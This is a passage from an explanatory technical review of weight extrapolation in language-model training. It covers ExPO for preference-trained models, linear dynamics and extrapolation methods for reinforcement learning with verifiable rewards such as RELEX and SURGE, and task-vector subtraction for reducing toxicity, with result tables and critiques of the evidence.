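The raw win rate rose by an average of 4.4 points, or 2.1 points after controlling for response length. For InternLM2 20B, the same control cut a ten-point gain by more than three quarters. The MT-Bench gains were below 0.15 for nine of the twelve models. The 2024 version of the paper reported a gain of 0.66 for InternLM2 7B because it gave the original model a score of 7.14 instead of 7.72.

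ExPO also raised the reward scores of 13 of 14 models that other researchers had trained with seven alternatives to DPO and RLHF. This is weaker evidence, because the same prompts and reward model were used both to choose α and to score the models. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) uses ExPO as a baseline for extrapolating reinforcement learning.

### Stopping preference training early

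To find out when extrapolation helps most, Zheng and colleagues repeated Zephyr's DPO training from the same SFT checkpoint and stopped after 10%, 20% or 40% of the steps. They compared these models with Hugging Face's fully trained one. The reward column gives the reward model's average score on the AlpacaEval instructions, on which the SFT checkpoint scored 3.42. The forecast column gives the result of applying the straight-line formula above to these scores.

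| Share of training | Chosen α | Reward, before and after | Straight-line forecast | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 3.97, 6.57 | 8.37 | 5.9%, 17.9% | 10.4%, 16.3% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 4.70, 6.95 | 7.90 | 8.6%, 22.7% | 12.9%, 21.3% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 5.77, 6.75 | 6.95 | 12.1%, 17.7% | 14.6%, 16.6% |
| 100% | 1.3 | 6.16, 6.52 | 6.98 | 14.7%, 18.0% | 17.3%, 20.2% |

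A model given a fifth of the full training and then extrapolated had a length-controlled win rate of 21.3%. The fully trained model had a rate of 17.3%, or 20.2% after extrapolation. Training and extrapolating the shorter run took about 3 GPU-hours, including half an hour to choose α, while full training took 12. Models given 10% and 40% of the training did less well. After extrapolation, both beat the fully trained model on reward and raw win rate, but not on length-controlled win rate.

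The earlier training stopped, the further the best point lay past the child, as the bowl picture predicts for an undertrained model. The straight-line forecast was too high in every row, most of all for the 10% run, which was extrapolated furthest. When α was too large, scores dropped sharply and answers became abnormally long because the models wrote gibberish or failed to stop.

### More training leaves less to extrapolate

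Extrapolation might only reproduce the effect of longer or faster training with less compute. Zheng and colleagues tested this on the 20% run by changing one setting at a time. Rewards are for the held-out prompts, and lengths are in tokens.

| Change to the 20% run | Reward before | Length before | Best α | Reward after | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.37 | 294 | 3.5 | 6.08 | 567 |
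| Two epochs | 4.93 | 338 | 1.3 | 5.06 | 362 |
| Three epochs | 4.47 | 323 | no gain | | |
| Twice the learning rate | 5.20 | 374 | 1.5 | 5.54 | 495 |
| Four times the learning rate | 5.33 | 365 | 1.4 | 5.52 | 434 |
| Pairs with the largest length gap first | 5.05 | 748 | 1.4 | 5.11 | 875 |
| AdaGrad optimiser | 3.42 | 246 | 16 | 6.25 | 603 |
| RMSprop optimiser | 4.88 | 344 | 1.4 | 5.08 | 381 |

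Extrapolating the original run raised the reward more than any change to the epochs or learning rate, so extrapolation isn't equivalent to changing either. But each of these changes made extrapolation less useful. The optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates) show the same trade-off. AdaGrad learned the least by itself but gave the best model after extrapolation.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the model learns as training goes on. In their preference data, the preferred answers average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so a model can learn that longer is better instead of learning what makes an answer good. Extrapolation would then amplify the preference for length. To test this, they trained first on the pairs in which the preferred answer was longer by the widest margin. Extrapolation gained almost nothing at 20% of the steps and nothing at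 40%.

The experiment shows that biased data spoils the direction of extrapolation, but length bias can't be the whole explanation for the other rows. The original run gained the most from extrapolation among the runs using AdamW, the default optimiser. Its answers also nearly doubled in length, to 567 tokens, far longer than either kind of answer in its training data. Excluding the run with the deliberately biased order, the longer a model's answers, the higher its reward after extrapolation.

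### Do the judges reward length?

Longer answers may be better, and length alone doesn't earn a high reward, since the biased run's 875-token answers scored only 5.11. But every score so far came from a language model, and language models are known to favour long answers when they act as judges. In an example from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which involved preference training without extrapolation, a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than a model trained on a simpler signal. It did worse on AlpacaEval 2.0, probably because that benchmark corrects for length.

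The length-controlled win rate is therefore the fairest of ExPO's measures, and the gains on it are real but modest. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), which adds an extrapolation step to each round of repeated preference training, also relies mainly on this measure because both people and GPT-4 favour longer answers. But the correction removes only the effect of length. If preference training also taught a model to use a tone or layout that the judge likes, extrapolation would exaggerate that too, and the win rate would rise even if the answers were no better. The AlpacaEval and MT-Bench tests used no human raters.

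### Pairs that failed

The 2024 version of the ExPO paper lists four other kinds of pair for which extrapolation did not work:

- a pretrained base model and an SFT model trained from it
- two SFT models with different base models
- two SFT models with the same base model
- two models from separate RLHF runs

In the last three, neither model was trained from the other, so the line between them doesn't follow the direction of any training run. If the two are about equally good, the best point is likely to be near the middle. Averaging two SFT models with different base models may not even produce a working model.

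The SFT model is trained from the base model, but extrapolating from the base model past the SFT model usually brought no improvement and sometimes made the model collapse. Zheng and colleagues report that the extrapolated models had trouble ending their answers or printed formatting markers in the wrong places. They suspect that SFT changes the weights too much for a straight-line approximation, because it uses a higher learning rate and more steps and teaches the model new things, such as the chat format.

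Storm-7B, trained with three rounds of DPO, collapsed when extrapolated to α = 1.1, the smallest step Zheng and colleagues tried. They think it had overfitted to the reward model that guided its training. But Snorkel 7B and Llama-3 8B, also trained with repeated DPO, improved at α = 1.3, so extrapolation can still help after several rounds.

### Extrapolation from the base model

In *Extrapolation Merging*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) got better results with base and SFT models. They fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 14 billion weights on 52,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4. They kept the two best SFT checkpoints from each model and extrapolated each checkpoint from the base model, with α between 1.1 and 1.5. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and school examinations. The benchmarks differ between the first two models and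 the last two.

| Base model | Base | SFT checkpoint | Best extrapolation | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 59.2 | 67.6 | 70.9 | 1.5 |
| | | 68.1 | 69.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 64.4 | 69.6 | 71.5 | 1.4 |
| | | 69.3 | 71.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.6 | 40.8 | 42.2 | 1.3 |
| | | 41.6 | 42.1 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 42.2 | 48.6 | 48.8 | 1.5 |
| | | 48.5 | 48.4 | 1.1 |

All but one of the eight checkpoints improved, the exception being one of the two from Mistral-Nemo. For four, every α in the range gave a better average than the SFT model. Averaging the two extrapolated models of each family, in proportions chosen by trial, raised the scores a little further. The final models beat the better SFT checkpoint by 3.2 points for Qwen2-7B, 2.9 for Qwen1.5-14B, 1.2 for Llama-3-8B and 0.5 for Mistral-Nemo.

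These gains are overestimates, because Lin and colleagues chose the checkpoints, α and the shares using the same benchmarks they report. For Mistral-Nemo, only two of the nine shares they tried beat the SFT model, so its half-point gain could easily be luck. Selection is less likely to explain the Qwen gains, which are larger and hold over a range of settings.

Each Qwen model's gain comes mostly from one benchmark, on which fine-tuning had already raised the score a lot. For Qwen2-7B it is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the base model scored 22%, the first SFT checkpoint 42% and its extrapolation 58%. For Qwen1.5-14B it is a set of Chinese university entrance questions, where the corresponding scores were 44%, 68% and 80%. On a test of general knowledge in Chinese, fine-tuning lowered Qwen2-7B's score from 83.1% to 80.7%, and extrapolation lowered it further to 79.9%.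 Similarly, in a separate experiment, fine-tuning had made a small Gemma model worse at GSM8K and at a coding test, and its scores fell steadily as α increased.

Some of the improvement on GSM8K may come from how the model writes its answers rather than from better arithmetic. Qwen2-7B's score of 22% looks suspiciously low, since the older Qwen1.5-14B scored 61% before any fine-tuning. The coding results also look odd, because all eight fine-tuned, extrapolated or merged versions of Qwen2-7B have exactly the same score, 67.68%.

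The results of Lin and colleagues and those of Zheng and colleagues may be compatible. Zheng and colleagues judged free-form answers, which a model ruins if it fails to stop in time. A program that looks for one number or letter may still mark a rambling answer correct. The models may also differ in how much fine-tuning they received. Lin and colleagues used a fairly small dataset, which may have left their models undertrained, but neither group measured how far SFT had moved the weights in the pairs they extrapolated from base models.

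### An independent test on mathematics

Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, extrapolated released models from several developers to α = 1.5 and scored them on 150 or 200 GSM8K problems. The table shows the DPO models, which start from an SFT checkpoint, and the SFT models, which start from a base model.

| Model | Stage | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3 8B | DPO | 74% | 83% | 86% |
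| Olmo-3 7B Think | DPO | 83% | 87% | 87% |
| OLMo-2 7B | DPO | 61% | 74% | 74% |
| Olmo-3 7B Instruct | DPO | 76% | 71% | 63% |
| Zephyr-7B beta | DPO | 37% | 37% | 23% |
| Tülu-3 8B | SFT | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Olmo-3 7B Instruct | SFT | 69% | 80% | 40% |
| Olmo-3 7B Think | SFT | 69% | 83% | 31% |
| OLMo-2 7B | SFT | 66% | 61% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B (Zephyr's parent) | SFT | 32% | 34% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | SFT | 72% | 8% | 0% |

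All six SFT models got worse, and most of them collapsed. This matches what Zheng and colleagues found and suggests that Lin and colleagues' success doesn't extend to typical released SFT models, at least at α = 1.5. The two Olmo-3 SFT stages changed the weights by about 15% of their overall size, over a hundred times as much as the DPO stages that followed.

Three DPO models kept their gains or improved slightly with extrapolation, but the two that DPO had not helped with mathematics lost accuracy. Zheng and colleagues saw the same effect in their own partly trained models. DPO improved those models on a test of truthfulness and lowered their GSM8K scores, and ExPO exaggerated both changes. The side effects were usually smaller in the twelve released models. The Zephyr result also conflicts less with ExPO than it appears to, because Zheng and colleagues had used a reward model to select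 α = 1.1 for the same model.

Shiromani calls the extrapolation tests inconclusive, partly because the scoring depended on the format of the answers. The prompts were plain text without the chat format that these models had learned. SmolLM2, a small model, dropped from 45% to 4% on GSM8K because it mostly stopped writing the phrase that the scoring program looked for, which appeared in 182 of 200 answers before extrapolation and 20 afterwards. On harder competition problems with a different scoring rule, it dropped only from 19% to 15%.

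The test also casts some doubt on whether extrapolation succeeds because the weight changes are small. Shiromani predicted in advance that an update would keep at least half of its gain at α = 1.5 if it had changed the weights by less than 1% of their size, and would lose more than half otherwise. On the competition problems, five models had gains large enough to judge, and the prediction was right for only one. Three models with larger changes kept most of their gains, and one with a smaller change lost its gain. Five models are too few to be conclusive, but the size of the change evidently doesn't determine the result on its own.

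### When training did not stop short

ExPO can help only if preference training stopped before the best point along the direction it was moving the weights. Zheng and colleagues take their results as a sign that many released models were undertrained. Seven of the twelve models fit that reading, because the α selected for them using the reward model was 1.5, the largest value allowed, and they might have improved further with a larger one. But the twelve models date from 2023 and 2024, and most came from small or academic teams.

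More heavily trained models may gain nothing from extrapolation. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) added the weight changes from Meta's post-training of Llama 3 (SFT and preference training together) to the base weights of the newer Llama 3.1, scaling the changes by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. Performance mostly peaked near 1.0 in models of 8 and 70 billion weights. This differs slightly from ExPO, because the changes came from a different base model and included SFT, but it suggests that Meta had stopped close to the best point.

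A single α also scales every part of an update equally, although training may have overshot in some respects and stopped short in others. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) describes a method called SCALE, which freezes the change that SFT made and trains a small gate to reduce, reverse or extend it according to how uncertain the model is. SCALE improved three models at mathematics and coding without damaging their general ability. But the gate has to be trained, and plain extrapolation was meant to avoid further training.

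## Can extrapolating a reinforcement learning run replace further training?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes a lot of computing time because the model has to write thousands of long answers at every training step. Yang, Fan and colleagues estimate in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) that a single step for a model with 1.5 billion weights takes between 1.5 and 4 hours on one RTX A6000 graphics card, and a run has hundreds or thousands of steps. If the weights move in a predictable direction, a developer could train for a short while and extrapolate the rest of the run.

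There is good evidence that extrapolating the weights can produce a better model than the last checkpoint that training reached. For three small models, extrapolation has also matched the model that a full run would have produced, but only with a well-chosen stopping point. There is little evidence that it can beat every checkpoint of a full run, and the best of that evidence comes from a method that does not extrapolate in a straight line.

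### Weights that move in nearly straight lines

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded every weight at many points in an RLVR run and fitted a straight line to each one's value against the training step. They measured the fit with R², the share of a weight's variation over the run that the line accounts for. A weight that moves at a constant speed has an R² of 1.

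They did this for 12 RLVR runs, covering models from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, three training algorithms and several datasets. In every run, more than 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7, and the median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87. In an SFT run, the median R² was 0.43 and only 26% of the weights had an R² above 0.7.

The SFT weights' R² of 0.43 suggests they moved no straighter than a random walk. A weight that took random steps with no preferred direction would score about 0.44 on average, because a random walk usually ends some distance from where it began. By the same measure, the RLVR weights clearly moved straighter than a random walk. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the SFT run used a different model and dataset, and its learning rate was 100 to 1,000 times as high as in the RLVR runs.

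The models' outputs changed steadily too. Wang and colleagues took a fixed set of answers written by the starting model and tracked the log-probability that each later checkpoint gave to each token. The median R² was between 0.73 and 0.84. Words such as "wait" and "but", which often mark where a model reconsiders its reasoning, became steadily more likely.

### Why noisy rewards might straighten the path

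Wang and colleagues tested three simple explanations and rejected them:

- **Small updates.** Over a short enough distance any smooth path looks straight. But weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7, and so did the weights in a run with ten times the usual learning rate.
- **The optimiser.** AdamW smooths its updates by carrying momentum from one step to the next. With plain SGD and no momentum, the median R² was still 0.81.
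- **Earlier fine-tuning.** SFT might have left the model in an unusually flat region. But the weights of a Qwen3-8B base model that went straight to RLVR had a median R² of 0.87.

Their own explanation is that the reward is noisy. RLVR gives every token in an answer the same credit, depending only on whether the final answer is right. It therefore penalizes correct steps in failed solutions and rewards mistakes that the model later repairs. Over many answers these errors largely cancel, and training favours patterns that are common in successful answers. Rare and subtle patterns get lost in the noise, so training keeps moving the weights in about the same direction.

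They also prove a result about GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem with one another. Let p be the model's success rate and v the average direction in weight space that makes the starting model's successful answers more likely. The GRPO update is then approximately

√(p/(1 − p)) · v

The direction v is fixed at the start of training. The factor in front, which sets the speed, rises only from 0.5 to 2 as the success rate rises from 20% to 80%. The possible error in this approximation grows with the distance from the starting weights. The proof also assumes that the weights move so little that each one's effect on the answers hardly changes, which is more plausible for a short run than a long one. The theorem describes the average update, so it doesn't show that noise causes the straightness.

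The evidence that noise straightens the path comes from an experiment with SFT. Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the loss on randomly chosen tokens, which pushes the model away from the right token. This raised the median R² from 0.43 to 0.58. Applying one random sign to a random-length opening of each answer raised it to 0.57. Adding more noise lowered it again, and the noisy SFT runs were still well short of the RLVR ones. A more direct test would be to make RLVR less noisy by judging each token separately, but that required too much compute.

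If the path is straight, later training mostly amplifies what early training found. Wang and colleagues take this as support for the view that RLVR strengthens reasoning patterns a model already has rather than teaching it new ones. Extrapolation can only continue the direction seen so far, so it misses anything the model would have learned for the first time late in the run.

### Projecting two checkpoints forward

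Wang and colleagues began with the simplest kind of extrapolation. They took the checkpoints at steps t0 and t1 and computed where the weights would be at a later step t if they kept moving at the same speed. The path coefficient is

α = (t − t0)/(t1 − t0)

With checkpoints from steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose as the target step increased, and peaked at around step 900 (α = 3). Up to that point, the extrapolated models were more accurate than the step-300 checkpoint, without further training. Accuracy then fell, as one would expect if the estimate of the direction were noisy, because extrapolation multiplies any random error in the later checkpoint by α.

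Wang and colleagues also extrapolated the logits of two checkpoints instead of their weights, which requires running both models for every token. This averaged 46.7% across three mathematics tests and a coding test, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training. They suggest that it avoids the damage RLVR can do late in a run, when a model's answers lose their variety. The advantage may not be general. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* tested the same method on three other models, and for all three, extrapolating logits was the least accurate of five kinds of extrapolation on the MATH benchmark.

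### Alternating real and extrapolated steps

To keep errors from growing, Wang and colleagues returned to real training at regular intervals:

1. Train normally for m steps.
2. Work out the average change per step over those m steps.
3. Add that average change to the weights n times, without generating any answers or computing any gradients.
4. Go back to step 1 from the new weights.

With 20 real steps and 100 extrapolated ones per cycle, the model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps. Ordinary training needed 1,100, or 6.1 times as many. In its nine cycles, the model also took 900 extrapolated steps, for a total of 1,080, so each extrapolated step improved the model about as much as a real one.

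The saving was smaller at a higher target accuracy. To reach 40%, a schedule with 100 real and 100 extrapolated steps per cycle needed 900 real steps, while ordinary training needed 1.6 times as many. Each extrapolated step therefore replaced at most about 0.6 of a real one. The 6.1-fold saving applies to a lower accuracy that ordinary training also reaches, and the last few points are harder to gain by extrapolation.

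The table compares the two approaches after the same number of real steps. Scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, a 500-problem mathematics test and a coding test.

| Real training steps | Ordinary RLVR | Real and extrapolated steps |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 42.1% | 43.8% |
| 400 | 43.5% | 45.6% |
| 800 | 44.8% | 46.6% |
| 1,200 | 45.9% | 46.8% |

The alternating run was one to two points ahead at every budget. The gain came from mathematics, and on the coding test the alternating run was slightly worse at 200 and 1,200 steps. Each cycle had 300 real and 600 extrapolated steps at the 400-step budget, and 100 of each at the other budgets.

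A higher learning rate also moves the weights further per step, but raising it tenfold lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 32%. A single update is almost all noise, with a correlation below 0.03 with the main direction of the run, and a higher learning rate magnifies the noise along with the signal. Extrapolation removes much of the noise by averaging over 20 or more steps before it moves the weights a long way.

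Other methods also try to skip steps during a run. *Skip What You Can Predict* (2026) describes one that uses two probes to measure how the weights are currently moving, then projects several steps ahead. The paper contrasts this with extrapolation from saved checkpoints, which has no correction. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) extrapolates along a curve instead of a line and then continues with real training. It argues that change along the main direction doesn't grow at a constant rate and that straight-line forecasts get worse late in training.

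### RELEX

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, from May 2026, introduces a method called RELEX that uses every early checkpoint instead of two. It treats each weight matrix separately:

1. Train for a short time and save a checkpoint at every step.
2. For each checkpoint, subtract the starting weights to get the change so far. Write the changes as rows of a table, one row per step.
3. Find the single direction that accounts for as much of the table as possible, using a standard calculation called singular value decomposition (SVD).
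4. Measure how far each checkpoint has moved along that direction, and fit a straight line to this distance against the step number.
5. Read off the line's value at the target step, and add that much of the direction to the starting weights.

Suppose a matrix has only two weights, and after steps 1, 2 and 3 they have changed from their starting values by (1, 0.1), (2, 0.1) and (3, −0.1). The first weight is moving steadily and the second is only jittering. The main direction is (1, 0), the distances along it are 1, 2 and 3, and RELEX forecasts a change of (30, 0) at step 30. Extending a line from the start through the step-3 checkpoint gives (30, −1), because it multiplies the second weight's jitter at step 3 by ten.

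The RELEX team trained three Qwen models on MATH, a set of school competition problems, for 500 steps, by which point accuracy had levelled off. RELEX used the first 75 steps for the two smaller models and the first 100 for the largest, and projected the run to step 500. A projection to step 500 along the line from the starting model through step 75 would be α = 6.7. The table also includes results for ExPO, the method from the previous section, and for two-point extrapolation as in Wang and colleagues' first experiment.

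| Model | Steps seen | Start | Full run | RELEX | Two-point | ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, MATH | 15% | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 70.4% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH | 15% | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, MATH | 20% | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| 1.5B, average of six tests | 15% | 19.1% | 28.4% | 30.0% | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| 4B, average of six tests | 15% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
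| 8B, average of six tests | 20% | 30.8% | 47.1% | 46.2% | 43.7% | 41.7% |

The six tests are MATH and five sets of harder competition problems. RELEX matched the full run for the two smaller models and came within about a point for the largest. It also beat the other kinds of extrapolation in every comparison, though its lead over two-point extrapolation on MATH ranged from 2.8 points for the 4B model to 0.2 for the 8B model. The ExPO comparison is less informative because the RELEX team used a fixed coefficient for ExPO, whereas ExPO's inventors choose one for each model.

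Early training supplies most of the gain in these runs. Projecting just 25 steps ahead, from step 75 to step 100, already gives 67.8%, 79.6% and 83.7% on MATH for the three models. That is between 67% and 84% of the full run's gain. RELEX contributes the last 4 to 6 points, on which ordinary training spends at least 80% of its steps.

### One direction and a straight line

The RELEX team changed one part of the method at a time on the 1.5B model. The table shows accuracy on MATH after observing 75 steps and projecting to three targets.

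| Variant | Step 100 | Step 300 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELEX (one direction, straight line) | 67.8% | 70.1% | 71.6% |
| No SVD, raw weights | 67.4% | 69.8% | 70.7% |
| Five directions | 67.0% | 69.9% | 70.6% |
| Ten directions | 67.4% | 69.6% | 70.5% |
| Cubic curve | 66.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Neural network | 67.2% | 70.5% | 72.1% |

Using more directions didn't help. In one matrix the team examined, the first direction accounted for 81% of the variation captured by the top five and grew steadily, while the other four moved erratically. The differences are only about a point, so the choice of directions matters less than the shape of the curve. A cubic curve fits the observed steps more closely than a line but diverges sharply beyond them and ruins the model. The neural network was slightly better than the line at steps 300 and 500 and slightly worse at the others, so the results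 don't require a curved forecast, but they don't rule one out.

The number of steps observed matters more than any of these choices except the cubic curve. The next table shows MATH accuracy after extrapolating from four observation windows to the end of the original run and to twice its length.

| Model (full run) | Target step | 50 seen | 75 seen | 100 seen | 125 seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
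| 1.5B (71.5%) | 500 | 70.8% | 71.6% | 70.4% | 70.9% |
| | 1,000 | 66.3% | 68.4% | 71.2% | 71.6% |
| 4B (85.5%) | 500 | 84.1% | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.7% |
| | 1,000 | 78.3% | 73.6% | 61.3% | 50.9% |
| 8B (88.5%) | 500 | 84.7% | 87.0% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| | 1,000 | 22.7% | 50.4% | 82.4% | 85.6% |

The main comparison uses the windows (75, 75 and 100 steps) that gave the highest scores at step 500 on the same test. With any other window, RELEX scores 0.5 to 3.8 points below the full run. That is still impressive for a tenth to a quarter of the training, but it is better described as close to a full run than equal to one.

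Extrapolating from more of the run doesn't reliably help either. A longer window greatly improved the 8B model's long-range forecasts but worsened the 4B model's, and no window kept the 4B model near its peak at step 1,000. A developer who had stopped at step 75 would have had to test the extrapolated models to know which case applied.

### Similar accuracy from different weights

RELEX nearly matches the full run's accuracy, but it doesn't predict the full run's weights. For the 1.5B model, the RELEX team compared the weight change that RELEX predicted from the first 75 steps with the actual change. At step 100, the two changes had a cosine similarity of 0.72, and the predicted change was 1.26 times as long as the actual one. By step 500, the similarity had fallen to 0.35 and the predicted change was 2.7 times as long.

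Multiplying the two figures (0.35 × 2.7) gives the forecast's movement in the direction of the real change, which is about 95% of the real change's length. This estimate is rough because both figures are averages over many matrices. The forecast also moves sideways by about 2.5 times the length of the real change, but this does little damage. A large region of weights around the real endpoint evidently works about equally well, at least on these tests.

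This also qualifies the claim that the path is straight. The RELEX team reports an R² above 0.98 for movement along the main direction of most matrices. But they found that direction from the whole run, and the direction visible after 75 steps is noticeably different.

In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) also found that a model can closely match another's predictions while their weights remain far apart. They trained a model to copy the predictions of an RLVR-trained model that had started from the same weights. For a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model, this closed 99% of the gap in predictions on mathematics but only 11% of the distance in weights.

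### Recombining two checkpoints

Matching a full run saves computing time, but a developer who has already finished the run would want a model better than its best checkpoint. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues tried to build one with a method called SURGE, which combines two checkpoints of the same run, an accurate one (the anchor) and one that is nearly as accurate but writes shorter answers (the donor).

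For each weight matrix, SURGE takes the change that training made to the anchor and uses SVD to rank the directions in it by size. The leading directions define a block, large enough to hold about 95% of the squared size of the change. SURGE keeps the anchor's values inside the block and takes the donor's values everywhere else:

Δ = Δ_donor + P·(Δ_anchor − Δ_donor)·Q

Here Δ is a change from the starting weights. P and Q project onto the leading directions of the anchor's change, P on the output side of the matrix and Q on the input side.

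In a 2 × 2 example, the anchor's change has rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the donor's change has rows (2, 0.4) and (0.1, 1). With a block of one direction, SURGE takes the 3 from the anchor and the other three entries from the donor, which gives rows (3, 0.4) and (0.1, 1). No point on the straight line between the two checkpoints has these entries, because a single α applies to every weight.

Yang and colleagues tested this on two 1.5B models trained on mathematics, one from DeepSeek and one from Nvidia's Nemotron family, and on a 7B OLMo model trained on code.

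| Run and test | Donor | Anchor | SURGE | Best of 19 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 47.5% | 50.8% | 54.2% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, average of nine tests | 51.7% | 53.3% | 55.4% | not reported |
| Nemotron 1.5B, average of nine tests | 58.7% | 63.3% | 65.1% | not reported |
| OLMo 7B, HumanEval+ (coding) | 82.8% | 82.0% | 83.7% | 82.8% |
| OLMo 7B, MBPP+ (coding) | 68.4% | 71.2% | 71.2% | not reported |

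The combined models were at least as accurate as both sources in every row, and their answers were 5 to 13% shorter than the anchor's. Building one takes under a minute on a single graphics card. Yang and colleagues compared SURGE with a series of checkpoints on only two tests, so the only evidence that it beats every trained checkpoint is a lead of 3.3 points on AIME 2024 and 0.9 points on HumanEval+. The AIME 2024 lead amounts to four more correct answers out of 120, which sampling error could explain.

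The choice of block size also favours SURGE somewhat. Yang and colleagues tried nine sizes on each run, and on AIME 2024 two beat the anchor for the DeepSeek model and only one did for Nemotron. They chose the 95% rule after studying the mathematics runs and then applied it unchanged to the coding run, so HumanEval+ is the fairer test and its smaller gain is more trustworthy. The average over nine tests is better evidence that SURGE improves on its sources, since the DeepSeek model gained on all nine and the Nemotron model on eight.

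Ordinary weight arithmetic did worse than SURGE on the same two DeepSeek checkpoints. With the donor (step 2,600) at α = 0 and the anchor (step 3,600) at α = 1, six other points on the line scored between 44.2% and 49.2% on AIME 2024, all below the anchor's 50.8%. The two extrapolations, at α = 1.25 and 1.5, scored 47.5% and 49.2%. Averaging the last three checkpoints matched the anchor's 50.8%, and averaging the last six gave 49.2%. These scores are as noisy as SURGE's, but they give no evidence that linear extrapolation would have improved the model.

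### Going past the end of a finished run

OPDArena contains a broader test of that kind. Xu and colleagues took five Qwen base models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and trained separate copies of each with SFT and RLVR on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They then multiplied each trained model's change in weights from its base by a path coefficient α from 0.2 to 2, and measured accuracy on five mathematics tests and seven general ones.

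Extrapolating past the trained model (α = 1) often lowered accuracy on mathematics, the subject the models had trained on. General abilities stayed near the base model's level along the RLVR directions, even past α = 1, but declined quickly along the SFT directions. Xu and colleagues found that when a model beat its trained endpoint on both mathematics and general tests, it did so beyond the endpoint for RLVR and between the base model and the endpoint for SFT. Extrapolation therefore improved some RLVR runs, but not reliably.

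This is compatible with the RELEX results, because RELEX starts from a model that has had 15 or 20% of its training, like the undertrained child in the bowl picture. Xu and colleagues started from the end of a full pass through the data, when there was less left to gain. RELEX also had problems when it projected past the end of the original run, as when the 4B model collapsed at step 1,000. Zheng and colleagues had seen the same pattern in preference training, where the best α fell as training went on.

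RLVR may tolerate more scaling because it changes the model less, rather than because of anything special about reinforcement learning. On the general tests, SFT changed the models' predictions 8 to 13 times as much as RLVR did, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. For small changes, this distance grows with the square of the scaling coefficient α, so doubling an RLVR update would multiply it by about four and still leave the model closer to its base than ordinary SFT does. Xu and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times as high for SFT, and they note that the learning rate and length of training can shift the best coefficient.

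## What happens when one extrapolates away from a model trained to be worse?

ExPO and RELEX extrapolate away from a model that is worse because it has had less training. One can also make a worse model on purpose, by training a copy toward something unwanted, and then move the weights in the opposite direction. With the worse model at α = 0 and the model to be improved at α = 1, this means setting α above 1. Researchers have used this method to reduce toxic text, improve image generators and make a language model write programs that run faster.

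### Subtracting a task vector

Ilharco and colleagues also subtracted task vectors. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with high toxicity ratings to get a task vector for toxic writing, then subtracted λ times that vector from the original weights (α = 1 + λ). They had each model write 1,000 passages and used a classifier to count the toxic ones. They also measured each model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts ordinary text better.

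| Model | Toxic passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to raise its loss on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtraction cut the toxic passages from about 48 in 1,000 to 8, and it beat fine-tuning on non-toxic comments on both measures. Training the model to do badly on toxic comments destroyed the model. The random vector changed nothing, so the direction of the step matters, not just its size.

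Subtraction can also make a model forget a skill. For each of eight image classification tasks, Ilharco and colleagues subtracted the task vector from a large CLIP model. Average accuracy on the forgotten tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount, so this drop probably comes from disturbing the weights rather than forgetting the task.

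### Reversing a model's training on its own images

Removing a behaviour is easier than improving a model at its main job. Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, attempted the second with image generators. A generator that trains on its own images gets worse, because it drifts toward the kinds of picture it already makes too often. Neon reverses this drift:

1. Generate a set of images with the finished model, using its normal settings.
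2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on those images for a short time. The copy gets worse.
3. Subtract the original weights from the copy's weights, multiply the difference by a strength w, and subtract the result from the original weights.

If θ_s is the worsened copy and θ_r the original, the new weights are (1 + w)·θ_r − w·θ_s, so α = 1 + w. The method needs no new real images.

Alemohammad and colleagues tested this method on four families of image generator. Diffusion and flow matching models turn random noise into an image over many small steps, and few-step models do so in eight or fewer. Autoregressive models build an image piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. The scores are Fréchet Inception Distances (FID), which measure how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. ImageNet images were 256 pixels wide.

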